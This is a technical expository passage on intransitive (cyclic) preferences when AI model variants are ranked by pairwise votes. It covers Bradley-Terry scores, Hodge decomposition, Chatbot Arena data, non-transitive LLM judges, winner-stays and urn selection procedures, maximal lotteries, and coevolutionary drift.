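The order follows from the fact that the fit matches each variant's predicted wins to its actual wins. When all pairs have equally many votes, a variant with a higher score than another also has more predicted wins, because it does better against every opponent they share and wins their direct match-up. So the scores put the variants in order of their average win rates, which are 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B. (Voting theorists know this average as the Borda count, after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda.)

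Under equal sampling, then, a score shows how often a variant beats a randomly chosen rival from the same list. This is useful, but it can be a poor guide to any particular match-up. The score also depends on which variants are on the list. Suppose the developers add three exact copies of A. Each copy of A now has an average win rate of 54%, because most of its opponents are identical to it, while C's average rises to 56%, because it beats all four. C moves into first place although nobody's preferences have changed. If the votes followed the Bradley-Terry model, adding copies would not change the order.

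A poker player's average winnings can hide which opponents it loses to. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten language models play one another, with 20,000 hands for each pair. Grok 4 had the third-highest average winnings but a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Its average was high because of large wins over weak players, including GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches.

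### The ranking depends on which pairs meet

Equal sampling is a special case. If one of the three pairs in the example has no votes at all, there is no loop left, and the scores can reproduce both remaining win rates exactly:

| Missing pair | Fitted order |
|---|---|
| A and B | B, C, A |
| B and C | C, A, B |
| C and A | A, B, C |

Each variant comes first in one of the three cases, and each fit is perfect.

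Uneven sampling has a similar effect. With 100 votes on A against B and 1,000 on each of the other pairs, the order is B, C, A, the reverse of the order under equal sampling. The order reverses when each of the other pairs gets more than three times as many votes as A against B. At exactly three times, every variant wins half of its comparisons, and all three scores are equal.

*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) studies the same problem for Elo ratings and defines the "Elotope" as the set of final ratings that different match schedules can produce. Without intransitivity, the Elotope is a single point, so the schedule doesn't matter in the long run. The range of possible ratings grows with the cyclic component.

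When scores are fitted to the log of a winner-stays procedure that makes a single pass through a list, a perfect fit is not evidence that the judges' preferences are transitive. Every contest brings in one new variant, so the recorded pairs never form a loop. The fitted scores therefore reproduce every recorded win rate, however cyclic the preferences are, as long as no contest is unanimous.

### Splitting the log-odds in two

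When there are loops, a method called the combinatorial Hodge decomposition separates the log-odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic component that they can't. For three variants with equal numbers of votes, it takes three steps:

1. Add up the log-odds around the loop. In the example, this gives 1.386 + 0.405 + 0.405 = 2.197.
2. Divide by three. The result, 0.732, is the cyclic component of each match-up, always in the direction of the cycle.
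3. Subtract it from each of the log-odds. This leaves 0.654 for A over B, −0.327 for B over C and −0.327 for C over A.

The remainders sum to zero, so scores can reproduce them: 0.327 for A, 0 for C and −0.327 for B. With N variants and votes on every pair, the formulas are

s(i) = (the sum over j of the log-odds that i beats j) / N

cyclic component of i against j = log-odds that i beats j − (s(i) − s(j))

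*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) calls the score part gradient flow and the cyclic part curl flow. If some pairs have no votes, there can also be a harmonic flow, which runs around longer loops that can't be broken down into triangles. No set of scores can reproduce it either.

The usual measure of size is energy, the sum of the squared log-odds with each pair weighted by its share of the votes. The score part and the cyclic part are orthogonal, so their energies add up to the total. In the example, with equal weights, the score part has an energy of 0.64 and the cyclic part has 1.61, or 71.5% of the total.

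These scores differ slightly from the fitted ones (0.33 for A instead of 0.27) because the decomposition works on log-odds, whereas maximum likelihood matches numbers of wins, which are related to log-odds by a logistic curve. Okahara and colleagues point out that a balanced schedule therefore doesn't guarantee that a fit to wins and losses recovers the score part. Even the order can differ. If B beats A 55% of the time, A beats C 99% and B beats C 90%, B has the higher average win rate (72.5% against 72%) and comes first in the fit. But A comes first in the decomposition, because going from 90% to 99% more than doubles the log-odds. For the same reason, energy can exaggerate the importance of irregularities in lopsided match-ups, where they hardly affect who wins.

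*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that the two methods agree when all the win rates are close to 50%, and also gives how much information a single score loses. For small log-odds, the loss per vote in nats is one eighth of the average squared cyclic component (one nat is 1.44 bits). In the running example, the formula gives a loss of 0.097 bits per vote, and the exact figure is 0.086. This is a substantial loss, since a vote on an evenly matched pair carries one bit.

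### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

A single score can also put variants in the wrong order when no majority cycle exists. Xing gives an example with three answers whose true values, to a judge who had examined them fully, are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Real judges have limited time, so the log-odds depend on how much of the difference they notice:

log-odds = default + attention × difference in value

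The default, which is zero in the example, covers anything that shifts the choice regardless of value, such as the order of the answers. Attention varies from pair to pair but is never negative. Judges easily see that B is better than C, but A's larger advantage over C is hard to spot. At one setting of the example, A beats each of B and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time.

The majority is right in every pair, and A is the Condorcet winner. But A's average win rate is 60% and B's is 64%, so with equal sampling the fit ranks B first. The fitted scores are about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C, which implies that B beats A 53% of the time.

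The log-odds around the loop sum to 2.0, and the cyclic component makes up 31% of the energy. Without defaults, uneven attention cannot produce a majority cycle in this model, because every majority favours the better answer. A cycle can occur only if the defaults lead the majority to favour the worse answer in some pairs.

A close vote can mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way most judges miss. Xing proves that votes alone can't separate value, attention and defaults, because for any set of values, some set of defaults reproduces the observed win rates exactly. Neither more data nor a larger reward model resolves this ambiguity. A fixed bonus for answers in a familiar format is included in their scores, so it doesn't appear in the cyclic component.

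Low attention also increases the number of votes needed to tell which of two answers is better. That number grows with 1/(attention × difference)², so halving attention quadruples it.

Xing suggests recording how long judges take. In an existing experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. This is promising, but the task tested eyesight, not preference. The result also doesn't show that response times can distinguish a close pair from one with a hidden difference, because judges might be slow on both.

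### The cyclic component in Arena votes

Xing measured the cyclic component in a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which were 31% of the votes, and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group that remained had 32 models and 15,001 votes, which covered only 74 of the 496 possible pairs.

The cyclic component made up 4.2% of the energy. Some of that is noise, since an average pair had about 200 votes and so a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. To find out how much, Xing fitted Bradley-Terry scores, used them to simulate 2,000 new sets of votes with as many votes on each pair as in the real data, and measured the cyclic component in each set. It averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in one simulation in twenty. The probability of a value of 4.2% or higher was 0.008, which is low enough to reject the hypothesis that a single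 score per model generated the votes.

The strength of this result depends on how ties are treated. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the probability rose to 0.06 on the same pairs, and the excess was no longer significant when pairs with few votes were also included. Half-wins pull every win rate towards 50%, which could dilute a real effect. Changing the minimum number of decisive votes mattered less. The probability was 0.046 when the minimum was lowered to 50 and 0.008 when it was raised to 200.

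The practical loss is small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per vote compared with the observed win rates, or 0.0013 bits after a rough correction for noise. The running example loses about 65 times as much. Near 50%, a loss of 0.0013 bits corresponds to a typical error of about 2 percentage points in the predicted win rate. That hardly matters for models that are far apart on a leaderboard, but successive versions of one product can differ by less, as some of Meta's did, and the error could then determine which version has the higher score.

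The test also did not identify any particular cycle. The most cyclic set of three models was about three standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable given how many sets there were, so the evidence comes from the total across all sets. Several causes could produce that total, including uneven attention and the pooling of different judges and prompts. The extra decisiveness that Bakshi and colleagues found between related models would also produce it, without creating a majority cycle. The most cyclic sets did include related models (one contained two versions of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1), though Xing attaches no significance to this.

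### Cycles that disappear with more data

Counting cycles in raw results can be very misleading when samples are small. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues show this with Werewolf, a party game in which two hidden werewolves try to outlast six villagers, who vote each day on whom to expel. Eight language models played 31,472 games. In each game, one model counted as beating another if it scored higher.

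Over all the games, the results contained no cycles. The models formed a clean order in which each one beat every model below it. The researchers then drew random samples from the same games, with replacement, and counted the cycles in each:

| Games in each sample | Average number of cycles |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.048 |
| 31,472 | 0.047 |

A researcher with only 1,000 games would typically have found a couple of cycles and might have concluded that the models had rock-paper-scissors strengths. The cycles would likely have appeared because some of the models are closely matched. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, for example, had Elo ratings of 124 and 122, which gives Gemini an expected win rate of 50.3%, so chance can easily reverse their result in a small sample. The same arithmetic applies to votes, although the games did not measure preferences.

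### AI judges

Developers often use language models instead of human judges because the models are cheaper and faster. They also make it easier to look for cycles, since a researcher can run them on every pair of answers to the same question, in both orders, as many times as necessary.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge normally compares each model's answers with those of one fixed baseline model. They took four sets of three models and counted how often the judge's preferences among the three answers to an instruction were non-transitive. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the rate was 4.0% to 8.5% and was highest when the three models were of similar quality. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was 20.9% to 22.9% and barely depended on which models were compared.

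GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of non-transitive preferences was close to the 25% expected from coin tosses. For over 96% of instructions, at least one of its three preferences changed when the two answers swapped places. The main results average over both orders, which helps a good judge more than a poor one. GPT-4-Turbo was still non-transitive on some instructions where swapping the answers changed none of its preferences, so position bias isn't the only cause. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but made non-transitive preferences more common. Allowing it to declare ties made both problems worse.

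Nearly all the cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions. No majority cycles remained among the 20 models, though a few appeared when they judged each pair only once, in a random order. But a single score per model still didn't fit the win rates. GPT-4-Turbo's answers tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, so Bradley-Terry implies that GPT-4-Turbo's should also beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. They actually won 72% of the time.

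Small deviations like this are enough to change a ranking that depends on one baseline. Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models by their win rates against each model in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. (A round robin avoids the choice of baseline.)

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, report a far higher figure, 68.0% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, but it isn't comparable because they counted answers instead of sets of three. For each question, they compared each pair of answers from seven models in both orders and recorded a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. An answer counts as non-transitive if a chain of wins and ties leads from it to other answers and back again, unless all the answers in that group are tied with one another. This measure is so sensitive that if a judge ranks seven answers consistently in 20 of the 21 pairs but gives a tie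 between the best and the worst, all seven count as non-transitive.

To reduce non-transitivity, Yu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts. On average, 64.3% of answers were non-transitive under the trained judge. When they first removed the roughly 20% of verdicts that conflicted with a consistent order, the figure fell to 50.5%. Removing 20% at random had little effect. But the judge's agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, so the filtering improved consistency much more than accuracy.

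Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked whether such inconsistencies are random noise. They had seven open-weight models choose one item from every pair within each of four 50-item lists, judging which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which US city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. The models' choices violated strong stochastic transitivity more than a single set of scores with the same noise for every item would allow, even when the prompt wording and order of presentation were held fixed. GPT-OSS 20B produced an outright cycle on the car dilemmas. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

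Chawla and colleagues propose that the cycles come from Condorcet's paradox inside one model. They suppose that each answer comes from one of several Bradley-Terry rankings, each used with its own probability. In most cases, this mixture predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. The effective number of rankings ranged from 1 to 4.9, but the method became unreliable at five in tests on artificial data.

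Some of these rankings look like different values and others look like mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. It is hard to call that inconsistency a preference, and Denver appeared in a disproportionate share of the violations. In people's answers to the car dilemmas, 59% of choices protected children and pregnant women, while 26% protected doctors and executives.

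The mixture is only a partial explanation. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture needed only one ranking, although the earlier test had rejected a single ranking with uniform noise in nearly every case. Unequal noise could account for some of those violations. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that noise shared between items can look like several rankings.

Position bias and muddled facts caused many of the AI judge's cycles. Human voters may not make the same errors, so an AI judge's cycles are weak evidence that human preferences cycle. Those errors still affect the results when a team selects variants with an AI judge, but the team can measure them beforehand by showing the judge the same pairs repeatedly and in both orders.

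## Winner-stays selection among a fixed set of variants

Winner-stays selection carries forward only the identity of the incumbent. If developers pick each challenger at random, the sequence of incumbents is therefore a Markov chain, a random process in which the chances of each next state depend only on the present state. In *Tournament Solutions*, Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein compare the procedure to a table-tennis tournament in which the winner stays at the table and a random new player replaces the loser.

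Suppose that the list of variants is fixed, as when a team chooses among ten saved checkpoints, and that losers can return.

### When the majority always wins

With enough votes in each contest, the variant that most judges prefer almost always wins. In the limiting case where it always wins, a Condorcet winner replaces the incumbent the first time it appears as a challenger, and no later challenger can remove it. With ten variants, that replacement takes nine contests on average.

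If there is no Condorcet winner, every variant loses to at least one other, so no incumbent lasts for ever. In the running example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When A is the incumbent, half the challengers are B, which loses, and half are C, which takes over. In the same way, B replaces C half the time and A replaces B half the time. Over a long run, each variant must gain the place as often as it loses it. If a, b and c are the shares of time that each variant is the incumbent, then

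- for A: b/2 = a/2
- for B: c/2 = b/2

so each variant holds the place a third of the time. On average, every second contest changes the incumbent, and each change has the support of 60% or 80% of the judges.

With a longer list, some variants may drop out for good. The top cycle is the smallest non-empty set of variants whose members all beat every variant outside it. An incumbent from outside the set falls as soon as a member challenges it, and no outsider can then win the place back. In the long run, outsiders therefore hold the place none of the time. (*Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2016) gives the general rule for Markov chains: a state that the process can leave without any way back has a long-run share of zero.)

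Inside the top cycle, the incumbent keeps changing unless the cycle has only one member. *Tournaments in Computational Social Choice* (Suksompong, 2024) gives a short proof that a chain of wins leads from any member to any other. Suppose some member had no chain to another member, X. Then X and the members that do have a chain to X would beat all the rest and form a smaller set with the defining property, which is impossible because the top cycle is the smallest such set. *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (2021) notes that a top cycle with a single member is a Condorcet winner. Without ties, the top cycle can't have exactly two members, because one of them would beat every other variant.

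One result that goes against the order can make the top cycle very large. Suppose ten variants have a clear order from first to last, except that the last beats the first. All ten are then in the top cycle, because the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and so on down to the last, which beats the first. But they spend different amounts of time as the incumbent. Solving the same kind of equations gives 47% for the first variant, 26% for the second and 4% for the fourth. The last is the incumbent 6% of the time, more than the fourth, because its one win is over the most frequent incumbent.

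Suksompong describes a more general model, in which a stronger variant normally beats a weaker one but each pair has the same small chance of an upset. If the average number of upsets per variant grows with the length of the list, however slowly, the top cycle of a long list almost certainly includes every variant. Top cycles can also be very large when houses are assigned to people. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (2026) proves that with at least five people, the top cycle contains either one or two of the possible assignments or all but at most two of them. Knowing that the incumbent will end up in the top cycle may therefore rule out few or no variants, unless there is a Condorcet winner, as there is in most real elections.

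The rule for ties can also keep the incumbent changing. In a version that *Alternative versions of the global competitive industrial performance ranking* (2016) uses to rank countries, a draw passes the title to the challenger. Two equally good variants at the top would then keep replacing each other. If a challenger needs more than 50% to win, whichever of the two becomes the incumbent first stays.

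### When one vote decides

Now suppose that each contest consists of a single vote. The chance that the challenger takes over is the chance that it is picked times its win rate against the incumbent. With A as the incumbent, B takes over with probability ½ × 20% = 10% and C with probability ½ × 60% = 30%. The full set is:

| Incumbent | A next | B next | C next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 30% |
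| B | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Again, each variant must gain the place as often as it loses it:

- for A: 0.4b + 0.2c = 0.4a
- for B: 0.1a + 0.3c = 0.6b

The first equation gives a = b + 0.5c. Putting that into the second gives b = 0.7c, so a = 1.2c. The shares must add up to 1, which makes them 12/29 for A, 7/29 for B and 10/29 for C, or about 41%, 24% and 34%.

A benefits because the size of a win now matters. A beats B 80% of the time, but when the majority decided, that counted for no more than a 60% win. The shares happen to follow the same order as the average win rates, which are 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C.

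When a single vote decides each contest, even a Condorcet winner often loses its place as incumbent. Suppose one of ten variants wins 60% of votes against each of the others. As the incumbent, it loses 40% of its contests. After it loses, it has a one in nine chance of being the challenger in each contest and a 60% chance of winning if chosen, so it returns with a probability of 1/15 per contest. It is therefore the incumbent a seventh of the time, compared with a tenth if every contest were decided at random. With 101 votes per contest, its share rises to about 84%.

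### Where a single pass stops

Developers often go through a list of variants once and never bring back a loser. Parliaments vote on amendments the same way, and Brandt and colleagues call the procedure the amendment agenda. It always ends, but the winner can depend on the order of the list. In the A, B, C example, the last variant always wins because it beats whichever variant won the first contest.

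A single pass can also end with a variant that everyone likes less than the one they started with. Consider three voters and four variants:

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q | S | P | R |
| 2 | P | R | Q | S |
| 3 | R | Q | S | P |

Q is the first incumbent, and the challengers are R, P and S.

1. R replaces Q with the votes of voters 2 and 3.
2. P replaces R with the votes of voters 1 and 2.
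3. S replaces P with the votes of voters 1 and 3.

Each challenger wins two votes to one. But all three voters prefer Q to S, so three apparent improvements have left everybody worse off. The procedure never compares S with Q, and each voter lost more in the one change they opposed than they gained in the two they supported. (Voter 1, for example, went down three places when R replaced Q, then up one and up one again.)

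This is the worst order for these voters. If the four variants come in a random order, R is the final incumbent in 10 of the 24 possible orders, Q and P in 6 each, and S in only 2. Letting losers return doesn't eliminate S either. Brandt and colleagues analyse four options with the same pattern of wins, using random challengers and majority decisions. Their results imply that R is the incumbent 40% of the time, Q 30%, P 20% and S 10%. P and S each beat only one variant, but P gets twice as much time because it beats R, the most frequent incumbent. (Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages partly by the rank of the pages that link to them, works on a similar principle.)

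A Condorcet winner wins a single pass in every order, as *Dealing with incomplete agents' preferences and an uncertain agenda* (2009) notes. If there isn't one, every member of the top cycle wins in some order. Working backwards from S gives an order in which S wins. S beats P, P beats R, and R beats Q, so S wins if the order is Q, R, P, S. A longer list can be sorted by how many steps each variant is from the intended winner along the shortest chain of wins, with the most distant first and the intended winner last. At each stage, some newcomer from one step closer beats the incumbent, so the intended winner always beats its last opponent.

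The first incumbent survives a single pass only if it is the Condorcet winner, according to *On the Complexity of the Two-Stage Majoritarian Rule* (2023), while the last challenger needs to win only one comparison.

### Agenda control

Political scientists call the deliberate use of such orders agenda control. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a flying club's vote on which aircraft to own. It reports that in some circumstances a person can control a group's decision through the agenda alone.

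In theory, this power can be almost unlimited. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) studied options that vary continuously along several dimensions, such as spending on different programmes. Under fairly weak assumptions, a series of majority votes can lead from almost any option to almost any other. McKelvey adds that an agenda can even end at an option that every voter likes less than some alternative, as in the example with S.

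Feld, Grofman and Miller reply in *Limits on Agenda Control* that in these models it is much easier for majority votes to move the outcome towards the middle of the voters' preferences than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the middle. Even if a path to an extreme option exists, an ordinary sequence of proposals may not follow it.

Agenda control also depends on whether voters look ahead. In the example, voter 2 could foresee that P would lose to S, and so vote for R instead of P. R would then stay the incumbent and beat S, a result voter 2 prefers. According to earlier theory summarised in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, an agenda setter has almost dictatorial power over sincere voters but much less over strategic ones. The paper argues that this difference arises partly because earlier work studied only amendment agendas, and that other common kinds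 of agenda give the setter more influence even when voters are strategic.

People who compare anonymous AI outputs usually don't know which variants will come later, so they can hardly vote strategically. But the order of comparisons can affect which variant wins even if nobody manipulates it, as when a company tests versions in the order its teams finish them.

The remedy for a fixed list is to compare the survivor of a single pass with every variant it hasn't yet met. If it wins all those contests, it is the Condorcet winner, and if it loses one, no Condorcet winner exists, because every other variant has already lost a contest. In the four-variant example, one extra contest between S and Q would have revealed the problem. For ten variants, the pass and the check need at most 17 pairings, compared with 45 for a round robin. Suksompong gives a method that replaces the pass with a knockout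 tournament and needs at most 15. Finding the whole top cycle can take many more pairings, because a single unseen result may determine whether half of the variants belong to it.

### From one incumbent to a population

A developer doesn't have to keep only one variant. A company could serve several at once and send each a share of its users, then adjust the shares as people make comparisons. Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, analyse a simple procedure of this kind. It uses an urn of balls, each labelled with a variant:

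1. Draw two balls at random.
2. Ask a randomly chosen judge which of the two variants they prefer.
3. Relabel the losing ball with the winner's name, and put both balls back.
4. Occasionally, instead of doing this, draw one ball and give it a random label.

The last step is a mutation, and its probability per round is the mutation rate. A mutation can reintroduce a variant that has disappeared. The balls in the urn are a population of constant size, so preferred variants spread by replacing others.

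Where the population settles depends on how each variant does against the current mix. Define the margin of one variant over another as its win rate minus its opponent's. In the running example, A's margin over B is 80% − 20% = 0.6, while B's over C and C's over A are both 0.2. If a, b and c are now the shares of balls, the average margins against the urn are

- A: 0.6b − 0.2c
- B: 0.2c − 0.6a
- C: 0.2a − 0.2b

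Ignoring mutations, a variant spreads when its average margin is positive and shrinks when it is negative. All three margins are zero only if a = b and c = 3a, which gives 20% for A, 20% for B and 60% for C.

This mix is the maximal lottery, also called the von Neumann winner. It gives each variant a probability such that no variant wins more than half the time, on average, against one drawn from the mix. For instance, A wins 50% of its comparisons with copies of itself, 80% with B and 40% with C, so against this mix it wins 0.2 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% + 0.6 × 40% = 50%. The same calculation gives 50% for B and C.

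A maximal lottery is an optimal strategy for a game in which two players each secretly choose a variant and the player with the preferred variant wins. For rock, paper, scissors, it gives each option a probability of one third. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In the example with Q, R, P and S, it gives Q, R and P a third each and S nothing. Under winner-stays, S is the incumbent 10% of the time, even though everyone prefers Q to S.

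### What the theorem requires

Brandl and Brandt prove that the urn stays close to a maximal lottery most of the time if the mutation rate is low enough and the urn is large enough for that rate. How low and how large depend on how close the urn must stay and for what share of rounds. The result holds in the long run with probability 1, whatever the labels were at the start. The distribution of winners in the individual comparisons also approaches the maximal lottery.

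The mutation rate must be low because mutations pull every variant towards an equal share. In the running example, a rate of 2% moves the balance point only slightly, to about 21% for A, 19% for B and 60% for C. But the rate can't be zero, because without mutations chance eventually fills a finite urn with a single label, which then stays forever. Mutations also damp the swings that arise because A's growth helps C, C's growth helps B, and B's growth helps A. Without this damping, the shares would circle around the maximal lottery without approaching it, even in an idealised urn with infinitely many balls.

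A large urn reduces the effect of chance, but the rarer mutations are, the larger the urn must be. If mutations are too rare for the urn's size, one label takes over before the next mutation arrives. That label then acts as the incumbent, and each mutation introduces one ball of a challenger. In a large urn, a challenger with a win rate of 60% has about a one in three chance of taking over. At 80% the chance is three in four, and below 50% the challenger almost never succeeds. As a result, in the running example A and C are each the incumbent about 41% of the time and B about 18%, which is very different from the maximal lottery.

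When a Condorcet winner exists, the urn can be small. In Brandl and Brandt's example with three options, two thirds of voters prefer the Condorcet winner to each of the others. An urn of 70 balls and a mutation rate of 1 in 60 are enough for the winner's label to be on at least 90% of the balls in at least 90% of rounds. In a simulation with 50 balls, its label was on at least 45 of them in all but three rounds from round 177 onwards.

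Cycles demand more balls and rounds. For a three-way cycle with win rates of two thirds, Brandl and Brandt simulated 5,000 balls for 500,000 rounds, and for a cycle with more uneven majorities they used 50,000 balls and 10 million rounds. They don't claim that these are the smallest workable numbers, but they warn that the process may need many rounds to make poor choices acceptably rare. Collecting that many comparisons is feasible for a company with millions of users but not for a small panel of annotators.

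The outcome also depends on the replacement rule. *Reinforcement learning from comparisons* (2013) shows that an urn's composition may cycle if it gains a new ball for each winner and never loses any. Brandl and Brandt add that even the average composition over time doesn't settle. In a version that draws three balls at a time, a variant that beats both others gains a ball, and if none does, one of the three is chosen at random to gain a ball. This urn converges to the maximal lottery for majority results, though slowly.

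### Why the two procedures give different shares

Both the urn and one-vote winner-stays use the same judges and the same win rates, but they lead to very different shares:

| Procedure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single incumbent, majority decides | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Single incumbent, one vote decides | 41% | 24% | 34% |
| Large urn, one vote decides | 20% | 20% | 60% |

The results differ because the two processes choose opponents differently. Under winner-stays, challengers come from the list, so B challenges A as often as C does, however rarely B wins, and A can keep benefiting from its 80% win rate over B. In the urn, both contestants come from the current population. As A spreads, fewer B balls remain for it to beat, so more of its contests are against C, which usually beats it.

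A stronger win can therefore have opposite effects under one-vote winner-stays and the maximal lottery. If A's win rate over B rises from 70% to 80% and nothing else changes, A's share under winner-stays rises from 37% to 41%. In the maximal lottery, A's share falls from 25% to 20%, while C's rises from 50% to 60%. A variant's probability in a maximal lottery doesn't measure its quality. C gets 60% because A could beat a mix with less C more than half the time, even though a majority of judges prefer B to C.

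Copies also affect the two procedures differently. Adding three exact copies of A to the list makes four of the six variants identical. Under one-vote winner-stays, the four together hold the place 72% of the time, up from 41% for A alone, because most challengers are now copies of A. In the maximal lottery, their combined probability stays at 20%. AI developers' lists often contain several near-copies of one model. If a team saves many checkpoints from one training run and few from another, winner-stays gives the first run an advantage unrelated to judges' preferences.

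The maximal lottery avoids that bias, and developers can find it without running an urn, either by computing it from a complete table of win rates or by using training methods that target it directly. But it can be awkward to deploy. In the running example, the company would have to maintain three variants and give B to a fifth of its users, although 80% of judges prefer A to B.

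## Winner-stays selection when every challenger is new

When developers build each challenger by modifying the incumbent, they aren't choosing from a fixed list, and an old variant returns only if someone saved it and enters it again. Selection therefore rarely cycles back to an earlier variant, but it can drift. Each incumbent has beaten the one before it, but nobody has compared it with the incumbent from fifty replacements earlier.

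Computer scientists know this problem from coevolution, a kind of evolutionary algorithm in which a candidate's success depends on its current opponents instead of a fixed score.

### The numbers game

*Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) uses simple games to show how a series of wins can fail to produce overall improvement. In one game, each variant is a pair of numbers, and higher is better for both. When two variants are compared, the winner is the one with the higher number on the dimension where they are closest.

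1. (0, 0) meets (1, −2). They are 1 apart on the first dimension and 2 apart on the second, so the first decides and (1, −2) wins.
2. (1, −2) meets (−2, −1). They are 3 apart on the first dimension and 1 apart on the second, so the second decides and (−2, −1) wins.

After two wins, the incumbent is lower on both dimensions than the starting variant, (0, 0). The starting variant would beat it in a direct comparison, which completes a cycle.

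The rule is very stylised. Nobody judges AI answers only on the quality in which they differ least. But the cycle arises because the criterion depends on the pair, and that can happen under more natural rules too. Suppose a judge goes by the largest difference. With two qualities marked on the same scale, this never produces a cycle, because it always picks the variant with the higher total. With three qualities it can:

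| Variant | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| First update | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| Second update | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| Third update | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Each update gains 3 points on one quality and loses 2 on each of the others. The gain is always the largest difference, so every update wins, but the third update is worse than the original on every quality.

### Where the process goes

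Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, study the simplest procedure of this kind, a coevolutionary hill-climber:

1. Make a random change to the incumbent.
2. If the changed variant beats the incumbent, it becomes the new incumbent. Otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat forever.

The main theorem assumes that variants are points on a plane and that changes are equally likely in every direction, up to a maximum length of 1. It also assumes that comparisons contain no noise and follow the same rule everywhere, so whether a change wins depends only on the change and not on the variant it modifies.

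Under these assumptions, the successful changes are independent draws from one distribution with mean m. After n replacements, the incumbent has moved n × m on average, while the random spread around that point grows only in proportion to √n. If m isn't zero, the incumbent therefore moves steadily in the direction of m, at a speed proportional to the length of m. If m is zero, the incumbent wanders at random and keeps returning close to places it has already been.

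Steady movement is not always progress, because later incumbents almost always lose to any given ancestor if m is a change that would lose. They almost always beat that ancestor if m is itself a change that would win.

Funes and Pujals define a process as having the Red Queen property if an early variant keeps beating later ones, however long the process runs. They prove that the hill-climber has this property exactly when m lies outside the set of winning changes. The name comes from a Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in place. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) traces its use in biology to van Valen's 1973 paper on why species go extinct.

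The numbers game shows that cycles in judges' preferences need not stop long-run progress. Half of the winning changes raise both numbers, a quarter raise the first and lower the second by more, and a quarter do the reverse. On average, a winning change adds about 0.12 to each number. About one in ten pairs of successive replacements leaves both numbers lower, as in the example, but these setbacks don't accumulate. After ten replacements, the incumbent would lose to the original about 30% of the time, and after 100, only about 1% of the time.

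Now suppose that a change wins if its direction is within 30 degrees of 12, 4 or 8 o'clock. Three equal steps, one in each of those directions, all win but return the variant to where it started. The winning changes cancel out, so m is zero. After 100 replacements, the incumbent is typically about 7 units from the original and has an even chance of losing to it.

In the worst case, the average winning change is in a direction that judges dislike. For example, judges might prefer the variant with more warmth and detail in total, but find it overdone when both rise about equally. Specifically, a change loses if its direction is within 15 degrees of raising both equally, and the opposite changes win. Most winning changes then add mainly warmth or mainly detail, but their average adds about 0.14 of each, which is the combination judges dislike. After 100 replacements, the incumbent loses to the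 original about 71% of the time, and after 400, about 97% of the time, even though every incumbent beat its predecessor.

### How far the theorem reaches

Funes and Pujals point out that the average winning change is exactly zero only under perfect balance, so in almost every such game the process moves steadily in some direction. But a small average is hard to distinguish from zero for a long time. If the average winning change has a length of 0.01, the steady movement takes about 5,000 replacements to match the random spread, which is more versions than any developer releases.

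The argument requires successful changes to come from a stable distribution, but they don't have to be equally likely in every direction. Developers choose which changes to try, so whether selection makes progress depends on what they propose as well as on the judges. If changes are random, the ones favored by a judge who goes by the largest difference will, on average, raise accuracy, clarity and tone. But if developers only propose updates that gain 3 points on one of these qualities and lose 2 on each of the others, the same judge's choices lower all three by an average of a third of a point per update, for as long as the updates continue.

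Two stronger procedures help with some of this. One collects several challengers that beat the incumbent and keeps the winner of a round robin among them. The other accepts a challenger only if it beats each of the last N incumbents. With large enough numbers, both steer towards the largest block of winning directions, which avoids the case where the average points into the losing region. Neither stops the wandering when the winning changes cancel out. (The full proofs cover only games with three blocks of winning directions.)

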